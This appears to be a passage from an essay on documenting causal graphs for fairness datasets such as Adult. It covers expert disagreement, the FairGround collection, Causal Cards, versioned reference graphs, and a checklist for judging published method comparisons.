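The link between follow-up and death also looks wrong. The follow-up column measures how long a patient was under observation, which ends when the patient dies, so a short follow-up is often a result of death. The team treats it as a cause, arguing that patients without consistent follow-up manage their disease badly and are more likely to die, and cites a study of specialist care. Readers can catch this mistake because the paper gives a reason for the link. If it had published only a diagram, they would have had to guess what the variable meant.

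### Several experts can still disagree

*Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* (Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues, 2025) describes four recent graphs built from expert knowledge. One of them, the Alzheimer's graph, combines the views of five experts who disagreed substantially. It includes every arrow that at least two of them agreed on.

That rule could cause problems for Adult. Suppose two experts draw an arrow from education to marital status and two others draw the reverse. Both arrows would pass, forming a loop. Even without a loop, the combined graph might be one that none of the experts believes. Publishing each expert's whole graph avoids both problems, since an evaluator can score the methods on every graph.

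Between 7 and 12 experts met repeatedly to build a graph of how COVID-19 affects the lungs, and independent experts then checked it. Meetings can clear up misunderstandings about what a column means, but they may also hide disagreement.

Instead of a full graph, the researchers behind the dataset on bus delays in Sweden list some arrows that must exist and some that cannot, and leave the rest open. The same approach would suit Adult. Without the survey weight, the second education column and "relationship", Adult has 12 variables and 66 pairs. A panel could forbid all arrows into sex, require one from weekly hours to income, and leave the disputed pairs open. Each open pair has three possibilities, an arrow either way or none, so five open pairs give at most 3⁵ = 243 graphs. An evaluator could score the methods on every graph without a loop.

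### What public collections offer

*Bias Begins with Data* (Simson, Fabris and colleagues, 2025) presents FairGround, a collection of 44 datasets for fairness research, and software that downloads and prepares them. The collection includes Adult, COMPAS and German Credit. People filled in 35 fields describing each dataset, such as its purpose, country, licence, sensitive attributes and which outcome is good for the person. The software calculates another 27, including how strongly each column correlates with the sensitive attribute.

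None of these fields records a causal graph, the order of events, or whether a column is a mediator or a confounder. FairGround can therefore show that "relationship" predicts sex very well in Adult, but not why.

FairGround would still be a good place to add graphs, because its software has version numbers and its curators welcome contributions. They also list variants of a dataset separately, including four of German Credit and three of COMPAS.

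Simson and colleagues used the collection to compare seven observational methods on 136 combinations of dataset and sensitive attributes. No method was consistently best, so a ranking on Adult alone is weak evidence of how the methods would rank on other datasets, even when the comparison uses no causal measure.

Dataset collections for causal discovery have graphs, but few of them are about social questions. *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026) lists the standard ones, which cover lung disease, patient monitoring in intensive care, car insurance, proteins and genes. *The Landscape of Causal Discovery Data* (Brouillard, Squires and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 167 papers on causal discovery. Of the datasets that were real or modelled on real ones, 56% came from biology, 6% from the social sciences and 5% from economics.

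Carnegie Mellon University's *Benchmarks* page is broader, including datasets on bank customers, Boston house prices and teacher burnout. For some datasets, its compilers have a reported "true" model, while for others they rely on background knowledge or common sense about which causal relations should exist. They don't indicate which applies to most entries, though they promise references to the ground truth "soon". The page doesn't list Adult, COMPAS or German Credit.

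### Causal Cards

Zanna and colleagues propose a form called a Causal Card, to accompany a fairness claim when it passes from analysts to auditors or managers. It has six components, and they filled one in for Adult:

| Component | Entry for Adult, in brief |
|---|---|
| Decision context and fairness claim | Whether race, sex, age and marital status have identifiable causal paths to income; an illustration, not for real decisions |
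| Causal representation | The graphs from PC, GES and FCI |
| Consequential assumptions and omissions | Only fully directed paths count; discrimination and inherited wealth are among the causes with no column |
| Stability and contestability | The graphs disagree about which paths exist |
| Epistemic status | "Assumption-sensitive / unresolved" |
| Governance response | Do not assert or deny a discriminatory path on the basis of one algorithm's graph |

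The status can be stable, assumption-sensitive or unresolved, and it applies to a specific claim rather than to a whole graph. This is sensible because one graph may support a claim about sex well and a claim about race poorly. The card for Adult doesn't quite follow this rule, since it gives one status for four attributes even though two of the three algorithms drew a direct arrow from sex to income and GES found no path from race.

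A reader could not repeat the analysis from this card alone, because it does not list the graph's arrows, give the number of records or explain how the columns were coded. It also leaves out the graphs that people have drawn for Adult. Zanna and colleagues acknowledge that they have no general rule for deciding which alternative graphs to include, and they have not tested whether auditors or managers understand or use the cards. For now, the card is a reasonable summary of a claim, but it would be more useful if it linked to a fuller entry for the dataset.

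### What a usable entry needs

The entry should begin with the exact data file, the number of records, the rules for choosing them and how each column is coded. FairGround's version of Adult has 32,560 records, one fewer than the version Binkytė and colleagues used. Its dataset on American communities also has one record fewer than theirs. Perhaps the software read the first record as column names.

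Losing one record hardly affects whether a graph fits the data, but recoding the variables can. When FairGround converts a dataset to yes-or-no values, it merges several sensitive attributes into one by default. If sex and race become a single column, a graph with separate arrows from each no longer fits.

The documentation should then give the evidence for each arrow. The Max Planck Institute's *Database with cause-effect pairs* is a good model. It has 108 small datasets, each containing a cause and an effect, with a file explaining which is which and where the data came from. In the accompanying paper, *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data* (2014), Mooij and colleagues defend an arrow from age to hourly wage in census data. They concede that changing a person's age is hard to define. But changing someone's wage is easy to imagine, and it would not change their age.

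A written reason for an arrow can also show that a discovery algorithm got its direction wrong. *Distinguishing Cause and Effect via Second Order Exponential Models* (2009) tested a discovery method on census data about sex and income. The result favored, by a tiny margin, income influencing sex. The paper counts this as an error because sex is determined almost at random, so no other recorded variable should confound the relation. This is a good reason to draw the arrow from sex to income, but a weaker reason to ignore confounding in Adult, where people were selected for having paid work.

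An argument for an arrow is stronger evidence than a citation. *Distinguishing Cause from Effect on Categorical Data* (2023) follows an earlier paper in treating arrows from occupation and type of employer to income as the ground truth for Adult. Both arrows are plausible, but a reader who doubts them has to search the earlier paper for a reason. Johansson lists the arrows in a convenient format, a table of each variable's direct causes. For marital status, the table lists age, education, type of employer, race and native country. An entry should also explain why sex is not on the list.

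For a disputed arrow, the entry should give the arguments for each direction and name the evidence that could settle the dispute. It should also list suspected hidden causes and the columns they might influence.

Judgements about which paths are acceptable belong in a separate file, so that people who disagree about them can still use the same arrows.

The alternative graphs should be complete, so that nobody has to assemble one from a list of disagreements. The entry also needs the code that calculates the scores and the software versions used. Nagesh and colleagues published every graph from their study because the results of GES and one other algorithm can change with the version of a numerical library when there are only 100 records.

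Finally, each graph needs a publication date, because language models may memorize it. Srivastava and colleagues gave a model only the names of three small standard networks and their variables. The model reproduced every arrow in those networks but got none right in four newer graphs.

### Three sample arrows

These entries show what the evidence for Adult could look like. They are starting points for argument, and a real entry would cite studies for each reason.

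| | Sex → income | Occupation → income | Education → marital status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | Sex affects income by some route other than the recorded mediators | People earn more or less because of the job they do | Schooling affects whether people marry and stay married |
| For | Nothing recorded could influence sex; PC and GES drew the arrow in one study | Different jobs have different rates of pay | Many people marry after finishing their education; Johansson draws this arrow |
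| Against | PC and GES did not draw it in another study, which used fewer columns | People may change jobs because they need more money | Some people leave school because they marry; Nabi and Shpitser draw the reverse |
| Hidden causes or selection | Only people with paid work are in the data | Skills and family contacts | Family background and religion |
| Status | Direction settled, existence disputed | Direction likely | Direction disputed |
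| Evidence that would help | Experiments on hiring; more detailed job records | Records that follow people as they change jobs | Dates of marriage and graduation |

Whether an arrow in the first column is "direct" depends on which of the dataset's columns the graph contains. Adult's occupation groups are broad, so if men more often hold senior posts within a group, the arrow from sex to income includes the effect of that difference. If the graph also contained a column for seniority, that part of the effect would be indirect. The entry should therefore list the graph's columns whenever it calls an arrow direct.

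### Would an official graph fix an error in place?

Researchers may stop questioning a graph once it is official. This has happened in causal discovery with a dataset on 11 proteins and other molecules in human immune cells, usually called Sachs. Brouillard and colleagues, who include Karen Sachs, found that it was the only real dataset in 35% of the papers that used real data. The dataset comes with a consensus graph based on the biological literature. That graph is not definitive, differs between studies, and often appears without its original loops.

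The consensus graph also seems to have drawn attention away from better evidence. The dataset includes experiments in which biologists altered the cells, so researchers could check whether a method predicts the effects. Fewer than 5% of the studies did this, and most instead compared the arrows their method produced with those in the consensus graph.

This is a serious objection to publishing one graph for Adult. But fairness researchers already reuse each other's graphs and call them "well accepted" or "established", often without giving reasons for the arrows. An entry that gave those reasons would at least let critics challenge them.

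Numbering the versions of the graphs would reduce the risk further. The Max Planck Institute doesn't guarantee that its causal answers are correct, but it keeps old releases and a log of changes. If the heart failure graph were maintained the same way, a critic could propose reversing the arrow between follow-up and death. The next release would contain the correction, and anyone could still use the old one to reproduce earlier results.

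Version numbers won't help much if everybody uses the first graph on the list, so the scoring code should have no default and return a separate score for each graph. Outsiders should be able to add graphs, with reasons for every arrow they change. Someone also has to maintain the set for years, and the promised references on the Carnegie Mellon page suggest how easily that work can stall. Under these conditions, a versioned set seems clearly better than the current habit of borrowing a graph from an earlier paper.

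### Judging a published comparison

Readers can ask the following questions about a comparison whose dataset has no documented graph. Poor answers about the graph are a reason to doubt the causal scores, but the accuracy and observational scores may still be sound.

1. Which version of the dataset did the researchers use, and how did they choose the records and code the sensitive attribute?
2. Do they give reasons for the arrows into and out of the sensitive attribute, or only cite another paper?
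3. Did some methods have the reference graph during training while others did not?
4. Does the causal measure capture the effect that each method was designed to remove?
5. Which hidden causes or selection rules could change the result?
6. Does the order of the methods stay the same on a rival graph?
7. Is the difference between the methods larger than the sampling error?
8. Could someone else recalculate the scores from the published data, graphs and code?
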